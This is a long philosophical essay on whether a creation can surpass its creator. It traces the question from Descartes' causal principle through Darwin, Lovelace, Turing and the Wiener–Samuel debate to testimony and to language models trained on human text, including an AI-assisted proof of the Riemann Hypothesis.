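# Can a creator's knowledge limit what it creates? Teachers, students and machines trained on human data

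## The question and the argument for a limit

An old argument holds that a maker can pass on only what it already has, so nothing it makes can be more capable than it is. Descartes relied on a similar principle when he wrote that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. In the twentieth century, engineers began to ask whether this limit applies to machines. People now ask this mostly about AI systems, which learn much of what they can do from human-written text.

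W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), described the case of a man who plays chess badly and wants his child to become world champion. What could stop him?

A father who plays chess badly seems, at first, to limit his child's play quite a lot. He cannot show the child a strong move that he cannot find, and when the child plays one, he may take it for a blunder and correct it. He could get around this by paying for a coach, buying books or driving the child to tournaments. But suppose he does none of that, and nobody else in the house plays. The child can still sit alone at the board and think, but what ideas would the child have to work with, if every idea about chess in the house came from a father who has few good ones?

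Written out in full, the worry is an argument with four premises:

1. The transfer premise: a creator can put into its creation only what the creator itself knows.
2. The no-other-source premise: the creation gets nothing from anywhere else.
3. The no-gain premise: working on what the creator put in cannot yield more than the creator put in.
4. The capability premise: an agent can be no more capable than its knowledge allows, so equal knowledge means equal capability.

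Conclusion: no creation can be more capable than its creator.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if all four premises are. By the transfer premise, whatever the father puts into the child lies within what he knows. By the no-other-source premise, the child starts from that and nothing else. The child may turn it over for years, but by the no-gain premise will end up knowing no more than he does. The capability premise then turns a ceiling on knowledge into a ceiling on play. (This takes one small assumption, that knowing less never makes anyone play better.)

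Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise, and it helps to specify which, because the premises concern different things. A friend who says "send the child to a chess club" denies the no-other-source premise. A friend who expects the child to improve through long hours of solitary practice denies the no-gain premise. A friend who says the child might apply the same lessons with a better memory and steadier nerves denies the capability premise. The transfer premise is the hardest to imagine being false. Perhaps the father could hand over a book of master games that he has never understood, though the book could also count as another source.

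Few people who hold the view state all four premises. Kevin Kelly gave only the intuition in *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, a post on his blog The Technium: "Surely their smartness can't come from our relative dumbness, right?" He then listed cases that point the other way, including pocket calculators. The AI researcher François Chollet reached a similar conclusion in 2017. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he argued that, as a purely empirical matter, billions of human brains have come and gone and none, on its own, has designed an intelligence greater than itself. This induction gives no reason why it cannot be done. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, makes this point with an analogy: the smartest chimpanzees build no rockets, but nobody infers from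 this that humans cannot walk on the Moon. The four premises, if true, would supply the reason that Chollet's induction lacks.

### What the words mean

The father is both the child's creator and the child's teacher, two roles that different people could fill. A creator is whoever or whatever brings a capable thing into being, such as a parent, a designer, a team that trains an AI system, or an earlier AI system. A teacher is the source of the examples, answers or statements from which a student learns. If the father had hired a grandmaster to teach the child, he would still be the creator, but the grandmaster would be the teacher. The transfer premise is about creators, but much of its appeal comes from thinking about teachers. For an AI system, the two are mostly different people, since the engineers who train it wrote very little of the text it learns from.

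Capability means how well an agent does at a stated task, by a stated measure. For the child, that measure might be games won under tournament conditions. Caltech's *Will Machines Become More Intelligent Than Humans?* gives a broader notion, a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. But a claim that one thing surpasses another is hard to test until somebody names the task. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) made a claim about one game when it suggested that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer".

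Knowledge is harder to define. Two players may have studied the same books, yet one still blunders when tired. If steadiness is not a kind of knowledge, equal knowledge does not obviously bring equal capability. A defender of the argument can reply that "knowledge" should cover every skill, including steadiness. The capability premise is then nearly true by definition, and the argument depends mainly on the transfer premise, which becomes the claim that a father can pass on only the skills he has.

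"Knows" has a second ambiguity, which probably causes more trouble. Explicit knowledge is what an agent can state or use now, with the time and memory it has. Implied knowledge is everything that follows from what the agent knows, even if the agent could never work it out. Someone who has learned the axioms of arithmetic, a handful of rules about numbers, knows every theorem that follows from them, but only in the implied sense. Similarly, the rules of chess determine which moves win, draw or lose in every position, so a father who knows how the pieces move has as much implied knowledge about winning as the world champion.

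The argument is valid only if "knows" keeps the same meaning throughout. The no-gain premise seems safest when it is about implied knowledge, because deduction reaches only what already follows from what is known. The capability premise seems plausible only when it is about explicit knowledge, since the father keeps losing. Someone who accepts each premise in its most plausible sense therefore has no reason yet to accept the conclusion.

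Claims to have outdone a teacher also vary in strength. A child might learn chess from three coaches, one strong in openings, one in the middle game and one in endings. After learning each coach's speciality, the child may beat each of them individually while knowing nothing that the three do not know between them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), a study of when models outperform the people they imitate, starts from the observation that developers train a language model to mimic a group rather than any one person, and it counts the model as successful if it beats each individual in the group. Outdoing the whole group is harder, and can mean either beating its members as a team or exceeding their combined knowledge. Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. MIRI took the game as evidence that humans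 often pool their abilities badly. So a student might beat its teachers as a team and still fall short of everything they know between them.

We also need to distinguish an individual creator from a civilization. Chollet's claim was about a single brain. He allowed that civilization as a whole, with its books, computers and institutions, may eventually produce an AI more intelligent than any one human.

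Lastly, being faster differs from judging better. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, played far better than any of its programmers. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the machine did some of the same sorts of things its programmers tried to do at the board, such as considering how the game might go, but much more quickly and accurately. One way to tell speed from judgment is to give the slower player more time. The child's advantage is speed if the father would find the same move given a week, but the child judges better if the father would still prefer the wrong move after a year. The line blurs at the extremes. Deep Blue's programmers could in principle have worked through its calculations with pencil and paper, but a single move would have taken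 them more than a lifetime instead of the minutes a chess clock allows.

### How a model learns

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Nearly all the models discussed here are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple interconnected units. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey by a large panel of experts, defines a model's weights as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections between those units. A large model has billions of weights.

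An algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers. Developers run examples through the network, and after each error the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the output would have been a little better. In the simplest arrangement, every example has a label, which is the answer a teacher gives for it. A photograph might be labelled "cat", and a chess position might be labelled with the move the father would play. Training pushes the model's outputs towards the labels, whether or not the labels are right.

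Language models start with a form of training in which the text supplies its own labels. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly these are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The training algorithm compares this with the word that actually came. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word:

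loss = −log p(next word | words so far)

A model receives a penalty of 0.69 if it gave the right word a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The average penalty over an enormous body of text is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people continue a given kind of passage in each way. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the result as an approximation to the distribution of language given its context, rather than a table of ready-made replies.

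A program generates text from such a model by choosing one word at a time according to the probabilities. This is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely words. At temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model trained on records of chess games gives three candidate moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. At a temperature of 1, the program plays them at those rates. At 0.5 the rates become about 78, 20 and 2 percent, and close to zero it plays the first move every time. At 2 they become roughly 47, 33 and 19 percent. Changing the temperature does not change the model's weights. Lin stresses the difference between the distribution a model has learned and the samples drawn from it, and argues that people believe a language model can only produce "the average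 of the internet" because they confuse the two.

After this first stage, developers usually use reinforcement learning. The model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the reward sometimes reflects human preferences and sometimes, as in mathematics and programming, comes from checking whether the answer is correct. Unlike a label, which gives the model an answer to copy, a reward only scores an answer the model has already produced.

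*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a modern form of the argument for a limit. It argues that predicting human text requires "only so many abilities", so ever larger models come closer and closer to the same fixed target. The paper restricts this claim to imitation, and says that reinforcement learning and AI-generated data could change what models learn and carry them far past humans. In terms of the four premises, there is a ceiling as long as the no-other-source and no-gain premises hold, but the argument leaves open what happens once developers add something besides human text.

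AI researchers also use "teacher" and "student" for pairs of models. In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a more powerful teacher model. The aim is a student that is cheaper to run but keeps most of the teacher's ability.

### What depends on the answer

Forecasts of AI far beyond human level depend on the conclusion being false. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version in 1965, in a passage that appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because this includes designing machines, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Each step requires a creator to make something that exceeds it, including the first, where humans build the machine. If the four premises are true, that first step is impossible.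 If one of them is false, that still would not guarantee an explosion, since each improvement might be smaller than the last or take more resources.

Recent work in mathematics challenges this conclusion. In May 2025 an opinion article, Mind Matters' *AI Ascends — But Not Above Its Teachers* (2025), argued that language models merely recombine known ideas, which restates the no-gain premise. It also proposed an "inarguable benchmark" of creativity, which was to solve a problem like the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which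 maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The title of computer scientist Aaronson's (2026) *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* uses the best-known insult for language models, which means that they stitch words together at random without regard to meaning.

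The Mind Matters article had asked for an AI that solves such a problem independently, and this one did not. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stressed that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work for months. That is a fair objection to crediting the machine alone, but it applies much less to the hundreds of mathematical results that the AI company OpenAI released in October 2026. Most of those came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report summarized by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Nobody who wrote the text that Claude learned from had a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to pass on. If the conclusion fails for even one task, at least one of the premises is false, and the remaining questions are which, and how far the failure extends.

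*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it around 2035. He fears that the same methods will work for anything one can definitely test, which he thinks includes making AI better at making AI.

The question also matters for supervision. If no creation could exceed its creator, people could always check an AI system's work using their own knowledge, because the system would never know anything they did not. The Riemann proof already casts doubt on this. By Alpöge's account it would fill some 60,000 pages in ordinary writing, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that mathematicians can barely read it. They can still trust it because a computer can check each step. No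 such program exists for judging whether a business plan is honest or a medical policy wise, so people would have to rely on their own judgement. Whether that can work depends, like the forecasts, on whether a student can surpass its teacher. If it can't, a system that learns from human judgements of such things will judge them no better than people do, but if it can, flawed human judgements might still be enough to train a system whose judgement is better than theirs.

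## Can a cause give what it does not have?

The transfer premise (a creator can put into its creation only what the creator knows) is a special case of a much older idea about causes in general. Nobody can hand over money they do not have, and a cold brick will not warm a bed. Philosophers have often taken cases like these as examples of a law that whatever is in an effect must already have been in its cause. If there is such a law, the father who plays chess badly cannot cause anyone to play better than he does.

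### Descartes' principle

The best-known version is in Descartes's *Meditations* (1641), where he wrote that the "total and efficient cause" of a thing must contain at least as much reality as the thing itself. An efficient cause is whatever brings a thing about, such as the mason who builds a wall. Descartes argued that any reality in the effect that the cause lacked would have to come from nothing. He concluded that the more perfect can never come from the less perfect.

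Thomas Hobbes, whose objections Descartes published with the book, asked how one thing could have more reality than another. Descartes answered that a substance, which exists in its own right, has more reality than a mode, which is a way that a substance is. A stone is a substance, as is a mind, and the stone's shape is a mode. An infinite substance, God, has more reality than any finite one. The father and his child are both finite minds, so they have the same degree of reality. Skill at chess is a mode of a mind, however great the skill, so the principle, taken literally, does not limit how well the child can play.

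Descartes also gave a stricter version in his replies to critics, writing that the effect contains nothing that was not already in the cause, "either in similar or in more eminent form". This version does seem to apply to chess. A cause contains something formally if it has that very property, as a hot iron has the heat it passes to water. It contains something eminently if it lacks the property but has others "so great as to take their place". Descartes believed that his mind had no shape or size, yet he thought it might contain both eminently, since a mind is a higher sort of thing than a shape. A loose modern example is someone who has learned to multiply. She does not have the product of two particular ten-digit numbers in her head, but she has something better, a method that gives the product of any two numbers.

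Descartes needed the principle to prove that God exists. He found in himself the idea of an infinite and perfect being, and he held that the cause of an idea must really possess as much reality as the idea represents. A finite mind does not possess that much, he argued, so the idea must have come from an infinite being. The Dutch priest Johannes Caterus objected that ideas need no cause of this kind. In the modernised wording published by Early Modern Texts, he said that "'representative reality' is merely a label, not anything actual". Descartes replied that if someone has in mind the design of a very ingenious machine, we can fairly ask where the ingenuity came from. Perhaps the person once saw such a machine, has studied a great deal of mechanics, or simply has a very inventive mind. This resembles the transfer premise, but the last explanation allows for a design that nobody taught the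 designer.

Descartes also denied that his parents had made him. He argued that whatever made him must itself think and must have the idea of all the perfections he ascribed to God. His parents had "only implanted certain dispositions in the matter" that his mind came to inhabit. On this view, the father in the chess example did not create his child's mind. Descartes also considered whether several partial causes might have produced him together, each supplying the idea of one perfection, as three coaches might each teach one phase of the game. He rejected this because he held that the unity of God's perfections is itself a perfection, and that none of the partial causes could have given him the idea of it. This objection does not apply to chess, where a student can learn openings from one coach and endings from another. His principle also concerns the total cause, which for a champion includes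 the coaches, the library and a thousand opponents. Even if the principle is true, the champion may still be better than any one of them.

A group of theologians and philosophers offered an apparent counterexample. The sun, rain and earth produce flies and plants, though none of them is alive. Many people still believed that flies could arise from rotting matter. Descartes answered that not knowing how flies come about is no reason to doubt something so evident. He added that flies either have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack or got that perfection from another source, in which case the sun, rain and earth were not their full cause.

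This reply protects the principle by making it impossible for any observation to count against it. Whenever an effect seems to exceed its cause, a defender can say that the cause contained the missing property eminently, or that there must have been a further cause. The principle therefore gives no grounds to predict that a particular child will play no better than a particular father.

Descartes does not seem to have thought that the principle that a cause cannot give what it lacks ruled out superior machines. *God's Machines* (Wheeler, 2008) discusses a passage from the 1637 *Discourse* in which Descartes allowed that a machine might do some things as well as people do them, "or perhaps even better". He expected any such machine to fail at other things, because each of its parts would suit only some particular action, whereas reason is useful in every situation. His argument concerns what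 mechanisms can do, and it would apply however much their makers knew.

A century later David Hume denied that anyone could know such a principle just by thinking about it. In works published in 1739 and 1748, he argued that a cause and its effect are distinct, and that nobody can infer the effect from the cause without experience. A man who had never encountered water could not tell from its clearness and fluidity that it would drown him. Hume wrote that, as far as we can know by reason alone, a falling pebble might put out the sun.

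Hume's argument does not show that makers can exceed their own limits. It shows that we have to find out, one quantity at a time. A body cannot pass on more energy than it has, and physicists learned this from experiment. Sharpness is different, since a whetstone with no edge of its own will put one on a knife. Knowledge is already unlike money or energy in one respect, because a teacher who gives it away still has it. (Information theorists have proved that processing cannot increase a certain carefully defined quantity, but the quantity is not skill.)

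### The design argument and its reversal

For centuries people used the principle mainly to argue in the other direction, from the excellence of a thing to the greater excellence of its maker. This is the design argument for God. *Animals and Machines* quotes a simple version by Thomas Doolittle, a seventeenth-century English minister, written as questions for a pupil. The pupil first agrees that nothing can make itself, because it would have to act before it existed. The pupil then agrees that a watch that keeps good time, a well-built house and a row of printer's letters that spell out words must each have had a workman. Doolittle then asks about the sun and the moon.

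William Paley, who gave the most famous version of the design argument in 1802, considered a harder case, in which the watch we find can make other watches. He argued that we should only admire the original watchmaker more, since a watch that produces watches adds no design of its own. He treated the immediate maker much as Descartes had treated parents, as passing on abilities that came from an earlier, greater mind.

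Hume had already suggested an alternative in his *Dialogues* (1779). In his example, the carpenter of a fine ship, whom we imagine to be a genius, turns out to be a "stupid mechanic" who copied other people's work. The craft had improved over many ages through trials, mistakes and corrections, and the carpenter may have understood little of why his ship was shaped as it was. Still, somebody had made each of those corrections, presumably with some idea of what a ship was for.

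Under Charles Darwin's theory of 1859, an eye or a wing can arise without anyone understanding how to make it. Living things vary, the variations that help them to survive and breed become more common, and the small differences add up over many generations. Robert Beverley MacKenzie, who attacked the theory in 1868, recognised this implication. He wrote that under the theory "Absolute Ignorance is the artificer", and that a maker with no idea how to build a perfect and beautiful machine could still produce one.

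MacKenzie thought this was absurd enough to refute the theory. In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, a 2012 essay for *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed with MacKenzie's reading of Darwin but didn't find the idea absurd. Dennett calls the older picture, in which every maker is grander than what it makes, a "trickle-down theory of creation", and Darwin's a "bubble-up" theory. He calls the general lesson competence without comprehension, the ability to do something well without understanding it. In an earlier address to philosophers, Dennett had applied the same passage to people. A few trillion cells, none of which understands anything, together make up a person who does.

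Dennett thinks that the mathematician Alan Turing did for arithmetic what Darwin did for design, by showing that a machine can calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. A hostile blog post with the same title as the essay, *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* (2013), quotes him on this and accuses him of "performing conjuring tricks". The parallel is at least looser than it looks. In Darwin's case the maker, natural selection, understands nothing. Turing's machine doesn't understand arithmetic either, but the engineers who build calculators know it very well. We can therefore learn a great deal from a bird's wing about whether an ignorant maker can produce an able thing, but little from a pocket calculator.

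A defender of the transfer premise has two replies to Darwin. One is that evolution is no creator at all, rather than an ignorant one, and that the wing's good design came from the environment, which killed off the birds with worse wings. This reply has considerable merit, but it gives up the no-other-source premise (that the creation gets nothing from anywhere else), and the argument for a limit needs both premises. The other reply is that God may have set evolution going, which is compatible with Darwin's theory. But a creator who set up such a process would not have needed to know in advance what a wing was, so the wing would no longer be evidence that its creator knew.

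### Lovelace and Turing

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. In the last note, Note G, she warned readers not to exaggerate its powers. The Engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She said it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. It could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate any truths, and its job was to help people use what they already knew.

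This became the standard argument that computers cannot outdo their programmers, though Lovelace's words may not support it. The same note contains a table of steps by which the Engine could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many branches of mathematics. Whoever writes these steps has to know how to calculate the numbers, but nobody has to know what the thirtieth one is. Lovelace herself expected people to learn something new about mathematics by putting it into a form the Engine could use.

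Turing took up Lovelace's objection in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He first asked how many people could pass the same test of originality, and who could be sure that their "original" work did not grow from a seed planted by a teacher. He then turned to what he considered a better variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not calculated carefully what they would do.

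An obvious objection is that this proves only that Turing was careless. He thought the objection rested on a mistake that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to make. They assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. People who assume this see no value in working out consequences, because they think they already know them.

Turing's other reply concerned future machines that could learn. He proposed writing a program that imitated a child's mind, which would be simpler than one that imitated an adult's, and then educating it. He expected the machine's teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Modern language models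 fit his description well, since no engineer chooses their weights.

### Wiener and Samuel

By the end of the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a checkers program that improved with practice. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, used learning machines of this kind in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) to argue that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He was opposing what he took to be the ordinary person's view, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in.

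Wiener explained how they do it. The simplest game-playing machine scores each legal move on several factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each with a fixed weight, and plays the move with the best total. A machine that learns also has a record of past games. Every so often it stops playing, works out which weights would best match the games that ended in wins rather than losses or draws, and resumes with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours, he reported, checkers machines were markedly better than the people who had programmed them, though still clumsy in the endgame.

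Wiener conceded that, in principle, people may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But he argued that a machine could finish its task well before anyone understood what it was doing, and he saw no guarantee that understanding would come within any particular number of years or even generations. One of his examples was a machine that had learned from war games when to launch a nuclear attack. In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, the historian Hong (2004) sees the essay as the start of a new conception of how people relate to machines.

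Samuel replied in the same journal four months later, although his own program was among Wiener's best evidence. In the extract on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions a machine seems to have, he said, are the programmer's or follow from them by the programmer's rules. He thought the only alternatives were to believe in magic or to believe that the human will is an illusion too. Others described computers similarly in those years. In the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) called a computer's conclusions "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it".

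I think the natural reading of this exchange, on which one of the two must be wrong, is a mistake.

 Samuel was right about implied knowledge. Given the program and the record of the games, every weight and every move followed, and with enough time he could have worked them all out on paper. Wiener was right about explicit knowledge. Samuel could not have stated the final weights before the machine arrived at them, and at the board he could not find the moves that beat him. What he had put in was a way of getting better at checkers, and he did not have to be very good at checkers to do that. (Where the record included other people's games, it also held moves that Samuel had not put in at all.)

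They still disagreed about who is to blame when a machine does harm. In comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession" and complained that people who shared these worries were blaming the computer for human failings. In the same comments, though, he confidently expected computers to move into many of the areas Wiener had once thought closed to them. Samuel's claim was mainly about where machines get their aims, and he evidently never meant that they would stay weak. A machine could take all its aims from its programmer and still be far better than the programmer at achieving them.

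Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book about religion, which asks whether any creator can "play a significant game with his own creature". In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, God is in a contest with the Devil, whom he made. The contest is a sham if God knows everything and can do anything, so it can be real only if God might lose and is therefore not strictly all-powerful. Wiener thought the inventor of a game-playing machine was in a similar position, as a creator with limits.

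His remarks about checkers show why the limits matter. An all-knowing player would find checkers as trivial as adults find tic-tac-toe, because the best move in every position follows from the rules. Human players know the rules too, but they can't work out most of what follows from them. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues showed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, after a computation they had begun in 1989. A creator can lose to what it has made unless it is all-knowing. An all-knowing creator has no gap between implied and explicit knowledge, so its creature could never show it a move it had missed.

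### What a builder has to know

Anyone who knows what a prime number is and can program a little can write a few lines of code that print the 10,000th prime, which is 104,729. Very few of these people could have named the number beforehand. They know how to build a process that produces it, which is different from knowing the number. A follower of Descartes could say that the programmer contained 104,729 eminently. But in that sense the father who knows the rules of chess also contains the play of a world champion, so the principle no longer limits how well his child can play.

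So only a weak form of the transfer premise holds. Someone who deliberately builds a process that produces an ability must know enough to build the process, but need not have the ability. Evolution suggests that even this knowledge is unnecessary when nobody builds the process.

The builder's knowledge can still greatly affect the result. Wiener noted that the learning machines could only weigh the factors on a fixed list, and he blamed their poor endgames on programs that used the same strategy from the first move to the last. Similarly, the father does not have to know any strong moves himself, but the child needs a method for finding them, and if the father picks a bad one, the child may practise for years without improving much.

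## Can students learn what their teacher does not know?

Most teaching looks more like telling pupils things than building a process that produces an ability. It seems obvious that a teacher can tell her pupils only what she knows, so if the transfer premise holds anywhere, it should hold in a classroom.

### Telling somebody a fact

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything one person tells another, in or out of court. According to the orthodox view, a listener can gain knowledge from a speaker's word only if the speaker already has it. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, sum up the idea as "I can't give you what I don't have." Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, compare an ignorant speaker to a friend who offers to pay your bar bill but is as broke as you are.

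Some apparent exceptions are easy to explain away. In one of Carter and Nickel's examples, a man with laryngitis gets his eight-year-old son to phone the internet company. The boy repeats the instructions without understanding them, and the man fixes his router. A defender of the orthodox view can say that the boy relays the company's words without vouching for them, so he does not testify to anything.

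Jennifer Lackey came up with a harder case. Stella, a fourth-grade teacher, believes in creation on faith, though she admits that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly favours evolution. She thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports, so she reads reliable books and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils believe her, and it seems that they now know it. Stella does not know it, because she doesn't believe it, and most philosophers agree that knowledge requires belief.

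Graham replied in *Can Testimony Generate Knowledge?* (2006) that this does not refute the orthodox view. The biologists whose work Stella read knew that humans evolved, so their knowledge reached the children through her even though she lacked it. Paul Faulkner made the same point and concluded that Lackey had refuted only a clumsy version of the principle. A better version requires that someone earlier in the chain knew, but not necessarily the last speaker.

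Graham thought a different case did refute the orthodox view. Mr. Jones, another creationist who teaches evolution because his job requires it, finds a fossil on a field trip. He correctly works out that the animal lived on that spot millions of years ago and tells his pupils so, though he does not believe the earth is that old. Nobody had known this fact before, so if the children know it, they are the first to know it.

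Carter and Nickel worried that a critic could dismiss Mr. Jones because he is not a practising scientist. Another objection to such cases is that if a claim appears in every textbook, the teacher has plenty of knowledgeable sources for it, whatever her immediate source believed. Robert Audi, a leading defender of the orthodox view, also pointed out that a teacher who says whatever the school requires would say it even if it were false, which makes her a poor person to learn from. If the pupils have reason to think the school requires only truths, they are relying on that reason as well as on her word.

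To meet these objections, Carter and Nickel describe three devout physicists with generous, unconditional grants from a religious foundation. One runs an experiment that he expects to show no sign of a particle whose existence would contradict his faith. He detects the particle and sends the result to *Nature*. The other two referee the paper, repeat the experiment and confirm the finding, but none of the three believes it. Stella, who can choose her own topics in an elective physics class, then teaches that the particle exists. Her pupils learn something that neither she nor the physicists knew and that was in no textbook.

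Tyler Burge accepts that no individual in such a chain has to know, but holds that the chain knows collectively, much as a team may produce a long proof that no member fully understands. Carter and Nickel suspect that this is dogmatic. A user can learn from an instrument that prints its readings in plain English, and we don't feel obliged to say that the instrument knows anything.

Who is right matters little for the transfer premise, because Stella, Mr. Jones and the physicists can all state the facts they teach, give the evidence and draw further conclusions from it. They have the explicit knowledge and lack only the conviction. The father in our example cannot find the grandmasters' moves, whereas a father who could find them all but thought the theory behind them was nonsense might still bring up a strong player.

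Horvath (2008), in *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety*, proposes a weaker requirement, which the unbelieving teachers all meet. Somebody in the chain of testimony must have had access to a reliable source other than hearsay. In one of his examples, a French philosopher called René thinks the external world is an illusion created by an evil demon. He looks over a wall at a soccer match and describes every move to a shorter friend. René believes none of what he says, but his eyesight is excellent, so his friend learns how the game is going. By contrast, in a country of blind people who told each other everything, nobody would find out that blood is red, because nobody would have seen it.

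Horvath then argues that even this requirement has an exception. In his example, Peter never tells anyone anything false. A one-time cosmic event makes him say that sound waves with frequencies between 20 Hz and 20 kHz occur. He has no source for this, but human speech produces such waves, so the sentence is true whenever anyone says it aloud. His friend Thomas believes it simply because he trusts Peter. Horvath concludes that Thomas knows it, on the theory that knowledge is true belief that could not easily have been wrong. He admits that one could reject the theory instead, and says that his weaker requirement holds in almost all real cases. The exception involves only one sentence, and I see no obvious analogue for skill, because a chess player needs a good move in thousands of positions that nobody foresaw.

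A more ordinary exception arises when the listener already knows something relevant. In Graham's example, Susan sees a woman knock over a statue in a library and tells Bill on the phone that Judy did it. Susan doesn't know it was Judy, because she is unaware that Judy has a twin, Trudy, who also works there and could easily have done it. Bill does learn from Susan that it was Judy, because he was looking at Trudy when he heard the crash.

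Jäger and Shackel (2025), in *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*, turn this sort of thing into arithmetic. They assume that knowledge requires some minimum degree of confidence, along with whatever else it requires, and that the listener updates by the standard rule of probability:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + bx)

Here b is the listener's odds against the claim before anyone speaks, and x is the probability that the speaker would make the claim if it were false, divided by the probability that the speaker would make it if it were true. Suppose knowing the claim requires at least 80 percent confidence. The listener starts at about 73 percent, so b is 3/8. The speaker is only 60 percent confident, and if the listener takes that confidence at face value, x is 2/3. The listener's confidence then rises to 1/(1 + 1/4), or exactly 80 percent, which is enough to know the claim, although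 neither person was confident enough before the conversation.

An 80 percent standard is lax, but the same principle holds for a stricter one. Someone who gives a claim odds of 5 to 1, and hears it from someone who gives it 4 to 1, can multiply the odds and end up at 20 to 1, or about 95 percent. This works only if the two have separate evidence. If both got the claim from the same newspaper, multiplying their odds would count the newspaper twice. The listener outdoes the speaker by having another source, so the premise that fails is that the listener has no other source.

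The debate remains open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* reports that much recent work tries to determine which versions of the orthodox view survive the counterexamples. Even if the orthodox view were entirely correct, we would learn little from it about skill. A father can pass on in full the fact that rooks belong behind passed pawns, but his child still has to notice when the advice applies and when to ignore it. No list of statements covers every chess position, so the child has to generalise from the positions the father mentioned to those he didn't, and may do it better or worse than he would.

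### Teaching that does not work by telling

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates compares his teaching to midwifery, his mother's work. Midwives in Athens were past childbearing age, and he says he is likewise barren of wisdom. He says his companions learn nothing from him but make progress by finding ideas in themselves. His job is to test whether those ideas are sound.

This would be an exception to the transfer premise if it worked, but in the dialogue it only partly works. Theaetetus offers three accounts of what knowledge is, and Socrates finds fault with each. Socrates can evidently recognise a bad answer without having a good one, which is useful in a teacher, but the conversation ends without a good answer.

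A less famous passage near the start describes something closer to an ordinary lesson. The mathematician Theodorus had been proving, case by case, that the sides of squares with areas of 3 square feet, 5 square feet and so on cannot be measured exactly in terms of a one-foot line. He stopped at 17. Theaetetus and a friend then found a single description that covered all such lengths by dividing the whole numbers into perfect squares and all others. The students went beyond what Theodorus had shown them, though Plato doesn't say whether their teacher already knew the general description.

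In the *Meno*, Socrates questions a slave boy who has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, then sees that this gives sixteen square feet instead of eight. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits he does not know. Socrates draws the diagonals, and the boy works out that a square built on a diagonal has the right area.

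Socrates insists that he has only asked questions, and infers that the boy's soul must have learned geometry before birth. A simpler explanation is that the boy already had the answer as implied knowledge, because it followed from what he could already do: count, multiply and see which triangles were equal. The case shows that a student can learn something without the teacher stating it, but it is not evidence against the transfer premise, because Socrates knew the answer throughout and drew the decisive line himself.

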